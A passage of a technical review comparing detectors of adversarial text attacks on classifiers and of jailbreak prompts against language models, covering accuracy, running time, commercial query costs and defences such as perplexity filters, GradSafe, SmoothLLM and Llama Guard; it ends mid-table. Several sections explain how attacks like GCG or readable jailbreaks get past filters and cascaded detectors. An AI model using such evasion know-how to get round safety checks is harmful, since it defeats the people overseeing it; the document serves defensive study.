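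Zhu and colleagues call RTD-Guard future-proof, but they tested it only on four attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. They assume that the attacker can query the victim model. The design relies partly on the idea that adversarial examples lie just past the decision boundary, where a small edit can reverse the prediction. Far-boundary examples break that assumption because they lie further past the boundary. They might make RTD-Guard's first step easier, since ELECTRA would have more altered words to detect, but masking five tokens might no longer reduce the victim model's confidence enough to raise an alarm.

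Zhu and colleagues' comparison also leaves out the low-confidence baseline. On AG-News, that baseline caught 95.2% of TextFooler's ordinary examples in Yin and colleagues' tests, while RTD-Guard caught 97.5% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. RDE scored almost the same in both, which suggests the two sets of tests were about equally difficult. RTD-Guard's high score on AG-News therefore doesn't show that it would still work once the attacker has removed the low-confidence clue.

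## Requirements, accuracy and running time side by side

Most detectors have more than one demanding requirement, so sorting them by just one makes some look less demanding than they are. Zhu and colleagues sort most earlier detectors by a single requirement: adversarial training data, white-box access or many queries. They place WDR among detectors that work "without training data" but need many queries, although WDR must be trained on labelled attacks. They list TextShield only under training data, but it also needs gradients. GPS needs labelled data, gradients and repeated passes through the victim model. VoteTRANS needs no training examples, but it needs an attack program to supply its replacement words.

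In the table, "training" means that the detector learns from adversarial examples, and "tuning" means that researchers used such examples to choose its settings or threshold. Nearly every detector needs some clean texts to set a threshold, so the third column lists only additional requirements. Query counts are for a text of L words and include the original prediction.

| Detector | Adversarial data | Further clean data | Access to the victim model | Output needed | Queries per text | Outside models and resources |
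|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence alone | None | None | Black-box | Confidence scores | 1 | None |
| Perplexity scoring | None | None | None | None | 0 | GPT-2 |
| RTD-Guard | None for training | None | Black-box | Confidence scores | 2 | ELECTRA |
| FGWS | Tuning | Word counts from the training set | Black-box | Confidence scores | 2 | WordNet, GloVe |
| Randomized Substitution and Vote | Tuning | Word counts | Black-box | Confidence scores | 26 | Synonym lists |
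| TextDefense | None for training | None | Black-box | Confidence scores | L + 1, fewer with sampling | None |
| VoteTRANS | None | None | Black-box | Hard labels | About 2.5L | Attack program, optional support models |
| MLMD | Tuning | None | Black-box | Hard labels | 3L + 1 | RoBERTa |
| WDR | Training | As many clean texts as adversarial | Black-box | Confidence scores | L + 1 | None |
| MDRE | Training | Training texts | Black-box | Hard labels | 1 | Several language models |
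| DISP | Training, on random edits | Texts to edit | None | None | 0 | Two copies of BERT |
| ADDMU | Tuning | Scores of clean texts | Control of dropout | Confidence scores | At least 111 | None |
| MLE, RDE | None | 8,000 training texts | Hidden features | Hard labels | 1 | None |
| UAPAD | Tuning | Unrelated texts | Word vectors, gradients during set-up | Hard labels | 2 | None |
| GradMask | Tuning | None | Gradients | Confidence scores | 2 | None |
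| GradMLMD | Tuning | None | Gradients | Hard labels | About 0.9L + 1 | RoBERTa |
| Sharpness-based detection | Tuning | None | Gradients at shifted word vectors | Hard labels | One per search step | None |
| GPS | Training | As many clean texts as adversarial | Gradients, hidden features | Hard labels | 21 | None |
| TextShield | Training | As many clean texts as adversarial | Gradients | Confidence scores | Several | None |
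| ADFAR | Training | The victim model's training set | Changes to the weights | Added output layer | 1 | Synonym lists |

Moon, Joty and Chi (2022) say their detector, GradMask, works without any prior knowledge of attacks. But in their IMDB tests with RoBERTa as the victim model, they masked one word for TextFooler and three for PWWS, so they apparently tuned the number to the attack.

### The shared benchmark

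Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because researchers often attack different victim models and choose their own test texts. Yoo and colleagues addressed this by publishing a common collection of adversarial examples, made by running TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj on four datasets against BERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. They generated the examples in advance because repeating the attacks for every test would take too long.

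The benchmark supports a balanced test and a paired test. In the balanced test, the adversarial examples come from one part of a dataset and the clean texts from another, in roughly equal numbers. In the paired test, both come from the same part, so each adversarial example appears alongside its original, and a weak attack yields few adversarial examples among many clean texts. The balanced test prevents the choice of attack from determining which clean texts the detector is tested on, a problem that affected WDR's earlier results on BAE.

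Zhu and colleagues used this benchmark to compare RTD-Guard with six other detectors on AG-News, IMDB and Yelp, with BERT as the only victim model. They don't say which kind of test they ran, but their F1 scores suggest it was the balanced one. For RDE against TF-adj on AG-News, they report an F1 of 91.3, while Yoo and colleagues measured 95.4 in the balanced test and 47.4 in the paired one.

### Accuracy

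The table shows AUC averaged over the four attacks, calculated from the scores that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Detector | AG-News | IMDB | Yelp | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| WDR | 96.6 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 96.5 |
| GradMask | 95.1 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 96.1 |
| RDE | 95.9 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| MLE | 91.8 | 94.0 | 65.9 | 83.9 |
| FGWS | 79.9 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.5 |
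| Perplexity scoring | 76.9 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

RTD-Guard had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was TF-adj on IMDB, where RDE scored 98.0 and RTD-Guard scored 96.5.

RTD-Guard leads the next three detectors by about two points, but a single detector's score can vary by at least that much between research groups. RDE's AUC against TF-adj on AG-News was 97.5 when Yoo and colleagues tested it and 95.4 when Zhu and colleagues did. Even if all of RDE's scores were replaced with the original ones, though, RTD-Guard would still lead in ten combinations and tie in one, so its lead over RDE seems real.

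The difference is clearer when each detector wrongly flags 10% of clean texts. At that false positive rate, RTD-Guard missed 1.9% of PWWS examples on IMDB, while WDR missed 7.5%, GradMask 8.7% and RDE 11.8%.

F1 is less useful for comparing the detectors because they apparently used different thresholds. In that PWWS test, RTD-Guard's detection rate at a 10% false positive rate would give an F1 of about 94.3, but the reported F1 is 93.0. The reported figure probably comes from RTD-Guard's fixed threshold of 0.09.

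Small differences on TF-adj also mean little, because the attack succeeds on about 5% of AG-News texts and so yields fewer than 400 adversarial examples from the full test set of 7,600.

WDR's F1 against BAE on AG-News was 91.1 here, higher than the 81.0 and 86.4 that Mosca and colleagues measured with their two trained versions. This fits the explanation that fragile clean texts caused many of the earlier false alarms. However, the victim model also changed from DistilBERT to BERT, and Zhu and colleagues don't say which attack they used to train WDR.

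### Running time

Zhu and colleagues also timed the detectors on 2,444 texts from the AG-News and TextFooler test, using an RTX 3090 graphics card. The last two columns are calculated from their totals.

| Detector | Total time | Time per text | Multiple of the unprotected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model alone | 8.9 s | 3.6 ms | 1.0 |
| RTD-Guard | 35.3 s | 14.4 ms | 4.0 |
| MLE | 40.6 s | 16.6 ms | 4.6 |
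| RDE | 63.9 s | 26.1 ms | 7.2 |
| FGWS | 78.3 s | 32.0 ms | 8.8 |
| Perplexity scoring | 123.1 s | 50.4 ms | 13.8 |
| GradMask | 168.3 s | 68.9 ms | 18.9 |
| WDR | 384.1 s | 157.2 ms | 43.2 |

RTD-Guard takes about four times as long as the victim model alone, though its paper describes the time as only marginally higher. Its two queries to the victim model take 17.8 seconds, and ELECTRA takes the other 17.5.

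WDR's running time is in line with the number of queries it needs. A typical AG-News item has 44 words and so requires 45 queries, and WDR took 43 times as long as the unprotected model. Zhu and colleagues call this infeasible for real-time use, which seems too strong for news items, since few people would notice a delay of 157 milliseconds. The bigger problem is that the service needs about 43 times as much computation. Longer texts also take more time, and a 215-word review would need about 0.8 seconds even if each query took no longer than on AG-News.

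Several of the other detectors took much longer than their requirements suggest. FGWS's two queries should take 17.8 seconds, so it probably spent about 60 seconds finding replacement words. FGWS chooses a replacement without considering the surrounding sentence, so a defender could choose a replacement for every word in the vocabulary once and store the results. With that change, FGWS could well be faster than RTD-Guard.

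GradMask needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the total should be around 36 seconds, almost the same as for RTD-Guard. Moon and colleagues estimate at most one forward and one backward pass, which seems to leave out the pass for the masked text. The measured time was 168.3 seconds, possibly because the implementation processed texts one at a time.

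For MLE and RDE, the times may include set-up. Both detectors make one pass per text, which takes 8.9 seconds in total. At the same speed, running BERT on the 8,000 training texts needed for fitting would take about 29 seconds. The total, 38 seconds, is close to MLE's 40.6. Adding the 25 seconds that Yoo and colleagues report for fitting RDE gives 63 seconds, close to RDE's 63.9. This could be a coincidence, especially as the 25 seconds come from another group's measurements. If the times do include set-up, both detectors would add little running time for each new text.

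Better implementations could therefore change the order of the other detectors, but WDR would stay at the bottom of the table. UAPAD, which wasn't in the comparison, is faster than RTD-Guard. It added only about 5% to ordinary classification time in tests by Gao and colleagues, but it needs access to the victim model's word vectors.

### The missing competitor

Zhu and colleagues left VoteTRANS out of the accuracy tests because they thought its many queries would take too much computation for an evaluation of that size. That may be true of the version with a support model, which took 1.42 seconds per AG-News item in the tests by Nguyen-Son and colleagues. Without a support model, VoteTRANS took 0.08 seconds in those tests, the same as WDR, which Zhu and colleagues included. On IMDB, this version took about twice as long as WDR. An accuracy test on at least AG-News would therefore have been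 practical, and VoteTRANS was the competitor most worth testing because it needs neither adversarial training data nor confidence scores.

### Results beyond BERT

Tests on BERT alone don't show how much the ranking of detectors can depend on the victim model. Zhang and colleagues compared four detectors on several victim models, using 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts for each test. The table gives the F1 scores for PWWS attacks on IMDB.

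| Victim model | FGWS | WDR | GradMask | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.1 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| ALBERT | 64.9 | 80.7 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| Convolutional network | 90.5 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| LSTM | 82.3 | 84.3 | 78.9 | 89.0 |

FGWS was the worst of the four on BERT and the best on the convolutional network. GradMask did well on BERT and ALBERT but poorly on the two older designs, and RTD-Guard may share this weakness.

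A detector's score can also differ between closely related victim models. Moon and colleagues measured an AUC of 83.8 for GradMask against BAE on AG-News with RoBERTa as the victim model, while Zhu and colleagues measured 94.5 with BERT. The two groups generated their adversarial examples separately, so the victim model may not explain the whole gap.

The comparison also leaves out short texts. In tests by Moon and colleagues on the single sentences of SST-2, GradMask's AUC against BAE was 79.4, and it wrongly flagged 61.7% of clean examples when set to catch 95% of adversarial ones. There are no corresponding results for RTD-Guard.

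Like most tests of these detectors, the comparison discards failed attacks and uses about as many adversarial texts as clean ones. Failed attacks don't cause a wrong prediction that masking the altered words could reverse, so RTD-Guard would probably miss many of them.

### Whether fewer resources cost accuracy

The results suggest that a detector can avoid all three demanding requirements without losing accuracy, at least against ordinary word-substitution attacks on BERT in texts longer than a sentence. But this conclusion is based only on RTD-Guard. FGWS and perplexity scoring have similarly modest requirements, and their average AUCs are 17 and 26 points lower.

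Extra resources made surprisingly little difference among the stronger competitors. RDE, GradMask and WDR have different requirements, but their average AUCs are within a point of each other. AUCs vary much more among the detectors with modest requirements, probably because ELECTRA is better at detecting substituted words than GPT-2 or a table of word frequencies.

More access may still help with short texts. Sharpness-based detection, which needs gradients, did much better than RDE on SST-2. For a defender who mainly classifies single sentences and has access to the victim model's gradients, the evidence for sharpness-based detection is therefore stronger than the evidence for RTD-Guard.

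## What the requirements mean for a commercial text service

Zhu and colleagues argue that requiring adversarial training data, white-box access or many queries conflicts with commercial use, because nobody knows the attacks in advance, the models are proprietary and customers expect fast answers. The argument about access doesn't apply to a company that owns its model, because it can read the model's features and gradients.

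### Three defenders

The provider owns the victim model and sells access to it. Customers send it texts, for example to moderate comments on a website. A security firm protects customers or tests the service for them, but doesn't own the model.

| | Provider | Customer | Security firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts it can inspect | All customers' texts, if privacy terms allow | Its own | Those its clients share |
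| Access to the model | Full | Outputs only | Outputs only |
| Cost of a query | Computation | Listed price, within a rate limit | The client's price and limit |

White-box access can reduce the computation a provider needs for detection. RDE uses features that the model computes anyway, and UAPAD added only about 5% to classification time, whereas RTD-Guard took four times as long as the victim model alone. Gradients are harder to get because software for running models often computes only forward passes, so the provider might have to run a separate copy of the model to compute them.

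Some customers have access to more than a model's outputs. A customer who trains a custom classifier on a provider's platform has the training texts but not the weights, and can use those texts to count words for FGWS or to train a substitute model. Customers can also run Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety*, a moderation service, on their own premises, which gives them control over the hardware but not necessarily access to the model's features or gradients.

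### Getting adversarial examples

The provider is best placed to collect real attacks, because an attacker who uses the service to search for a text that fools it sends the provider every version. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, TextFooler needed an average of 334 queries per news item, and many of these differ by only a word or two. A provider could look for such runs of near-identical requests without running a detector on individual texts. An attacker could evade this check by spreading the requests over several accounts, or by searching on a different model and hoping the result also fools the service. A customer sees the search only if the attacker submits each version through the customer's website.

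Privacy commitments can stop a provider from keeping the texts it processes. Microsoft states that it doesn't store user data after processing, although the sentence refers to a "translation process" and may come from the description of another product. A provider with such a policy could still run a detector on each text, but couldn't build a training set from real attacks unless customers agreed to share them.

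Real attacks also arrive without labels. If one text in a thousand is adversarial, someone would have to read about 1.5 million texts to find 1,500 adversarial examples, the number used to train WDR.

Making the examples is much easier. TextFooler needs about 412 queries per success on news items, so 1,500 examples take about 618,000 queries. These would cost a customer about $185 at the prices in *Amazon Comprehend*, the AWS price list for Amazon's cloud text analysis service. A commercial model may take more or fewer queries than BERT, and the terms of service may forbid attacks, but the price is hardly an obstacle. The bigger drawback is that the examples represent only attacks the defender already knows.

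Providers have also worked with much larger training sets. According to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier moderation model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. OpenAI used these examples to improve the classifier rather than to detect attacks, but the set is 46 times as large as the set of adversarial examples that WDR needs.

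A detector may need more work after the first training run because the victim model can change. In *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation service, OpenAI says it will continuously upgrade the underlying model and warns that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration. A detector's threshold is one such rule. The defender can reset RTD-Guard's threshold with clean texts, but WDR may need new adversarial examples and retraining. A customer can postpone this work by choosing a fixed version of the model, such as the September 2024 version listed on OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page.

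A provider can also withdraw a model. According to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, new customers can no longer use the service's classifier for unsafe prompts to language models. In the sample output, the suggested replacement reports its confidence as a word, such as "HIGH", so a detector that needs numerical scores wouldn't work with it.

### What current services return

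OpenAI returns a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment and violence. This is enough for RTD-Guard, FGWS and WDR, but the detector has to treat each category separately because a text can belong to several or none, so there is no single predicted class. If the service computes its scores in the usual way, WDR can recover the difference between the logits for a category with score p as log(p / (1 − p)). In OpenAI's sample response, the violence score of 0.86 gives a difference of 1.8. The sample scores have many digits, and some are below one in ten million, so rounding shouldn't be a problem.

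Microsoft's service instead rates severity from 0 to 7, which indicates how serious the consequences of showing the text would be, according to the November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Harm categories*. The rating doesn't measure confidence, so two texts may both be rated 0 even if the model's confidence that they are harmless is very high for one and close to even for the other. The sample response in Microsoft's *Text Operations* contains only categories and severities, and the default setting merges the eight severity levels into four.

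VoteTRANS and MLMD can treat these levels as hard labels. A defender could also adapt RTD-Guard to flag a text when removing suspicious words changes its severity level. The full scale would then be better than the default because it shows smaller changes.

None of these responses includes logits, hidden features or gradients. OpenAI also doesn't allow customers to train its moderation model further, which rules out ADFAR's approach of adding a detector to the victim model.

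Tests on film reviews and news don't cover another difficulty that arises in moderation. An attacker usually wants a harmful text to pass as harmless, the label a model gives when it detects nothing objectionable. Suppose an attacker changes "I will strangle you" to "I will throttle you" and the service labels the threat harmless. Removing "throttle" leaves "I will you", which is also labelled harmless, so the prediction doesn't change and RTD-Guard raises no alarm. FGWS or VoteTRANS could work better because they replace words and might put "strangle" back. A defender should therefore test masking and deletion on altered threats and insults before relying on results from film reviews.

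### The monthly bill

Suppose a website checks comments of 43 words, about the length of a typical AG-News item. At six characters per word, including the space, each comment has about 258 characters. AWS charges by units of 100 characters, with a minimum of three units per request, so checking one comment uses three units. For toxicity detection, the first 10 million units in a month cost $0.0001 each, the next 40 million $0.00005, and the next 50 million $0.000025. Customers who need more than 100 million units a month have to ask for a quote.

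Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* lists sentiment analysis at $1.00, falling to $0.50 above one million units a month and $0.25 above five million. These are prices per 1,000 units, as an earlier version of the list reproduced by O'Reilly shows, although the page appears to give them per unit. A unit covers up to 1,000 characters, so a 43-word text is charged as a full unit even though it uses less than half of one.

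The table gives the monthly bill in US dollars. An ordinary prediction takes one call, RTD-Guard and FGWS need two, WDR needs 44, and the masking part of ADDMU needs 101.

| Calls per text | AWS, 100,000 texts | AWS, 1 million texts | Google Cloud, 1 million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 995 |
| 2 | 60 | 600 | 1,495 |
| 44 | 1,160 | 5,050 | 12,745 |
| 101 | 2,015 | 9,325 | 26,995 |

The AWS figures for a million texts at 44 and 101 calls assume that the lowest listed price also applies above 100 million units. Google Cloud also invites customers to discuss prices above 20 million units.

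Volume discounts reduce the cost of extra queries. For a million texts, WDR makes 44 times as many calls as the unprotected service but raises the AWS bill only 17-fold, to about half a cent per text. That could be acceptable for loan applications or advertisements, but probably not for comments on a free website.

Short texts cost more per character to check because of the minimum charge. AWS bills a 20-word sentence of about 120 characters as 300 characters, and does the same for every altered copy. One of AWS's own examples bills 100-character comments as one unit each, without applying the minimum, so a customer with very short texts should confirm the price. Microsoft counts texts in records of up to 1,000 characters, so each altered copy of a short comment uses a whole record. Its free allowance of 5,000 records a month would cover 2,500 comments with RTD-Guard but only 113 with WDR.

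Custom classifiers have no such discounts. For real-time use, AWS rents capacity in units of 100 characters per second, and each unit costs $0.0005 per second, or $1,296 for a 30-day month. One unit could barely handle a million 43-word texts a month if they arrived at an even rate. RTD-Guard would need two units, for $2,592, and WDR would need 44, for about $57,000. The customer pays for this capacity even when it is idle, so a company that rents enough for its busiest hour could run additional queries at night at no extra charge, provided its texts can wait.

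### Rate limits and delay

A million texts a month is about 23 a minute. At that rate, RTD-Guard would make 46 calls a minute, WDR about 1,020 and ADDMU's masking part about 2,340. Google Cloud allows 600 requests a minute and 800,000 a day by default, so RTD-Guard stays within both limits, but WDR exceeds them. Customers can ask for a higher limit.

OpenAI's moderation service is free, so the main constraint is its rate limit. OpenAI sorts customers into tiers by usage and spending. The website in this example would need Tier 2 even without a detector, because Tier 1 allows only 10,000 requests a day. RTD-Guard would also fit within Tier 2. WDR would need Tier 4, and ADDMU's masking part would need Tier 5, which allows 5,000 requests a minute. These estimates are based on average traffic, and busy hours would need more requests per minute.

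AWS's *Guidelines and quotas* lists no fixed limit on real-time requests. The service gradually processes more requests when it has spare capacity, so a detector that suddenly sends 44 requests for every text may have to wait. The defender must also decide what to do with a text when some of the detector's queries fail. If the defender lets it through, an attacker could disable the detector by flooding the website with ordinary comments. WDR would reach the service's current limit with far fewer comments than RTD-Guard.

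A detector can limit the delay from many queries by sending them in parallel. If each call took 100 milliseconds, 44 calls in sequence would take 4.4 seconds. AWS also accepts up to 25 documents per request for features that have a batch operation, so WDR could send its 44 texts in two requests. Price and rate limits are therefore more likely than delay to stop a customer from using a detector that needs many queries.

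### How many alerts are real

The number of false alarms can cost more than the queries. Let r be the share of texts that are adversarial, d the share of these that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

Suppose a million texts include 1,000 adversarial ones, and a detector catches 98% of those with a false positive rate of 10%, roughly the rates Zhu and colleagues report for RTD-Guard against the PWWS and BAE attacks on news text. It catches 980 attacks and wrongly flags 99,900 of the 999,000 clean texts. About 1% of the 100,880 alerts are therefore real.

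If a moderator spent 30 seconds on each, checking every alert would take about 840 hours. At $20 an hour, this would cost about $17,000, compared with $300 for RTD-Guard's additional calls to AWS. Nguyen-Son and colleagues recommend that people recheck texts with unusual voting results, but at this attack rate such checks are affordable only if the detector flags far fewer clean texts. RTD-Guard could shorten the checks by showing the moderator which words it masked.

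For half of the alerts to be real with 98% detection, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, only 9% of alerts would be real. That assumes the stricter threshold still detects 98% of attacks, but a stricter threshold generally misses more, as it did for FGWS.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does with the text. A company that studies reviews to learn about its customers could discard a tenth of the reviews and still have plenty, although the results would be biased if the detector flagged some groups of writers more often than others. But a website that blocked a tenth of its users' comments would soon lose those users.

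Combining alerts from the same account is a cheaper way to use an unreliable detector. If the detector flagged clean texts independently at a rate of 10%, an honest user with 20 comments would have about a one in 140,000 chance of having ten or more flagged. In practice the errors aren't independent, since someone with an unusual style may trigger the detector repeatedly. Even so, moderators would do better to start with accounts that have many alerts than with a list of 100,000 single texts. This requires linking texts to accounts, which some providers and customers can do, but a security firm that receives texts without names can't.

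### Running a costly detector only on flagged texts

A defender can reduce the bill by running a cheap detector on every text and a costly one, such as WDR, only on the texts the first one flags. In the example with a million texts, the cheap detector flags about 100,000, and WDR checks only those. The table shows the share of attacks on news items that would reach WDR, based on detection rates that Zhu and colleagues measured at a 10% false positive rate. The last column gives the approximate monthly bill at AWS prices. Running WDR on every text would cost $5,050 a month.

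| Cheap detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity scoring | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% | $1,300 |
| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | $1,450 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | $1,450 |

Perplexity scoring needs no calls to the service, but it saves only about $150 compared with RTD-Guard and misses 77% of BAE's attacks, which then never reach WDR. RTD-Guard misses few attacks at this stage. If the service returns scores, the victim model's low confidence in its prediction can also signal an attack at no extra cost, although this method misses more attacks when the attacker searches past the decision boundary.

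Raising an alert only when two detectors both flag a text can also reduce false alarms. WDR catches about 94% of PWWS attacks on news at a false positive rate of 10%. If its errors were independent of RTD-Guard's, the two together would catch about 920 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 clean texts instead of 99,900. About 8% of the alerts would then be actual attacks.

The actual improvement is probably smaller, because both detectors look for predictions that change easily and so tend to make mistakes on the same clean texts. A defender should also compare the combination with RTD-Guard alone at a stricter threshold, which would reduce false alarms too and cost $600 instead of $1,450. Zhu and colleagues don't give detection rates for stricter thresholds, so their results don't show which is better. A costly detector that relies on different evidence, such as RDE, would be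 more useful.

This arrangement helps attackers, because a text that gets past RTD-Guard never reaches WDR. An attacker only has to fool RTD-Guard, whose language model is public, no matter how well WDR resists adaptive attacks.

Random checks would do little to reveal such attacks. Suppose perplexity scoring misses 770 of 1,000 BAE attacks, and the defender runs WDR on a random 1% of the unflagged texts. This sample of about 9,000 texts would contain about eight attacks, and WDR would raise roughly 900 false alarms. The defender would learn more by attacking the service with BAE and counting how many of the altered texts perplexity scoring misses.

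## The same requirements in detectors of adversarial prompts

A large language model writes a reply instead of choosing a class, and its developers usually train it to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. A prompt designed to get around this training is called a jailbreak. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, define the attacker's task as finding any prompt P for which

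JB(LLM(P)) = 1

Here JB is a judge that returns 1 if the reply is objectionable and 0 otherwise. Unlike the definition of an adversarial text, this definition includes no original text and no minimum similarity. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) explain that nobody checks prompts before the model reads them, so making an attack look innocent gains the attacker little. They suggest limiting the number of model evaluations instead.

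Open-ended replies make success harder to measure. The judge may be a list of phrases, another language model or a person, and their verdicts can differ. Robey and colleagues found that some judges count a jailbreak when the model only replies that the question makes no sense.

Queries also take far longer, because a language model runs once for every token it writes. In *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), a model with 7 billion parameters took 0.41 seconds to answer a prompt. That is more than 100 times as long as BERT took to classify a news item in Zhu and colleagues' tests, even though Hu and colleagues used a more powerful graphics card.

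Defenders have an advantage with jailbreaks, which usually contain a forbidden request, however well disguised. A detector can look for that request, so its training data doesn't have to include attacks. A film review altered by TextFooler, by contrast, is harmless in itself, so a detector has to find signs of tampering.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs only a language model, which can be the protected model or a separate one. It works against attacks such as GCG, an automatic method from 2023 that adds gibberish to a request. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests. The filter then missed at most 1% of GCG's prompts on each of five models.

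They also tried a windowed filter, which computes perplexity over ten tokens at a time and flags the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. This keeps normal text from hiding an odd passage, as it can when perplexity is used to score long reviews. When the attack also aimed for low perplexity, it almost always got past the plain filter, but the windowed one still stopped about 80% of the prompts. The plain filter wrongly flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one flagged 8.9%.

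Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, reduced false alarms by considering prompt length as well as perplexity. Ordinary prompts with very high perplexity tend to be short, while GCG's prompts are long. They trained a classifier on both features, using GPT-2 to compute perplexity. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, and its reported scores imply one or two false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary prompts. Real traffic might produce more, because those prompts came from the same collections as the training data.

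The classifier missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like normal prose. Unlike a plain filter, it also needs labelled attacks, and generating 1,407 of them took 50 hours on a data-centre graphics card, or about two minutes each.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same weakness in a perplexity filter used to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes. The filter worked very well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also cause false alarms. However, the filter may add no computation for a provider, since the model already calculates the necessary probabilities.

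### GradSafe

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to look for the forbidden request. It computes them for the model's weights, rather than for word vectors as GradMask and GPS do. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For unsafe prompts, these gradients point in similar directions in certain parts of the network. Xie and colleagues suspect this is because the changes would all disrupt the model's safety training.

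To find these parts, they used only two safe and two unsafe prompts. They divided the weights of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, into about 2.5 million rows and columns. For each one, they averaged the gradients of the unsafe prompts to get a reference r_k and measured how closely each prompt's gradient matched it. They kept the rows and columns where the average cosine similarity was more than 1 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. If g_k(x) is the gradient of a new prompt x in row or column k, the score is the average over the n that they kept:

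S(x) = (1/n) Σ cos(g_k(x), r_k)

GradSafe flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, GradSafe's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.755. Llama Guard, a detector trained on thousands of labelled examples, scored 0.635. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that models often mistake for unsafe ones, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard scored 0.889. GradSafe's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of XSTest's safe prompts.

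GradSafe's lead depends on the choice of examples. With randomly chosen pairs of unsafe prompts, it averaged 0.911 on XSTest, with a standard deviation of 0.042, so some pairs could make it score below Llama Guard. ToxicChat mixes jailbreaks with other toxic prompts and XSTest contains short, plain requests, so neither test measures how GradSafe would handle an attack designed to evade it.

GradSafe also depends on the model's safety training. On a version of Llama 2 without that training, its XSTest score fell to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. Xie and colleagues couldn't apply it to GPT-4, because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's gradients.

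### SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, works much like Randomized Substitution and Vote. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and collects the model's replies. If more than half are objectionable, it returns one of those; otherwise it returns a harmless one. The method works because small changes tend to stop GCG's gibberish from working. With two copies, which take only one extra query, GCG's success rate against Llama 2 fell from 52.0% to as little as 2.8%. With more than six copies, it fell below 1%.

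The changes can also reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest using the copies only to detect attacks, and answering the original prompt if the vote indicates no attack. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead rewrites the copies while keeping their meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and answer quality.

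Gradient Cuff uses repeated queries to measure how stable the model's decision to answer is. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and an answer the next. If the model refuses R times in N attempts, the refusal loss is

f(x) = 1 − R/N

Gradient Cuff first samples ten replies and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. Otherwise, it shifts all the prompt's word vectors by a small random vector and samples ten more replies, repeating this for ten random vectors u_i. The results give an estimate of the gradient:

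g(x) = Σ u_i × (f(x + μu_i) − f(x)) / μ

Here μ sets the size of the shift. A large gradient means small changes strongly affect how often the model refuses, so Gradient Cuff rejects the prompt. This resembles sharpness-based detection, but Gradient Cuff needs only harmless prompts to set its threshold.

The procedure takes up to 110 replies per prompt. Rejecting a prompt in the first step takes only ten, but every harmless prompt that gets an answer needs the full 110. It also requires access to the word vectors, so a customer who can send only text can't use it.

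Running the queries in parallel limited the delay to 4.59 seconds, about 11 times the normal response time. This probably understates the burden on a busy provider. A graphics card handling one prompt has spare capacity for the extra queries, but a provider would normally use that capacity for other customers.

### Llama Guard and labelled data

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a separate language model to recognise unsafe prompts and replies. Experts at Meta labelled 13,997 prompts and replies, and the researchers used three quarters of them to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The trained model takes a list of forbidden categories and the conversation as input and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score.

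An operator can change Llama Guard's policy by editing the list of categories in its instructions. On OpenAI's moderation test set, its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.837 to 0.872 when the instructions included OpenAI's categories and a few examples. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on its own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat. Part of that gap may come from the mix of prompts, because this measure tends to be lower when unsafe prompts are rare.

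Hu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 2, the successor to Llama Guard, alongside other defences. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Vicuna, a chat model from 2023, refused with each defence in place. AutoDAN and PAIR are automatic attacks that write readable prompts.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Encoded requests | Average of six attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Time per prompt |
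|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1.4% | 24.4% | 43.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% | 0.44 s |
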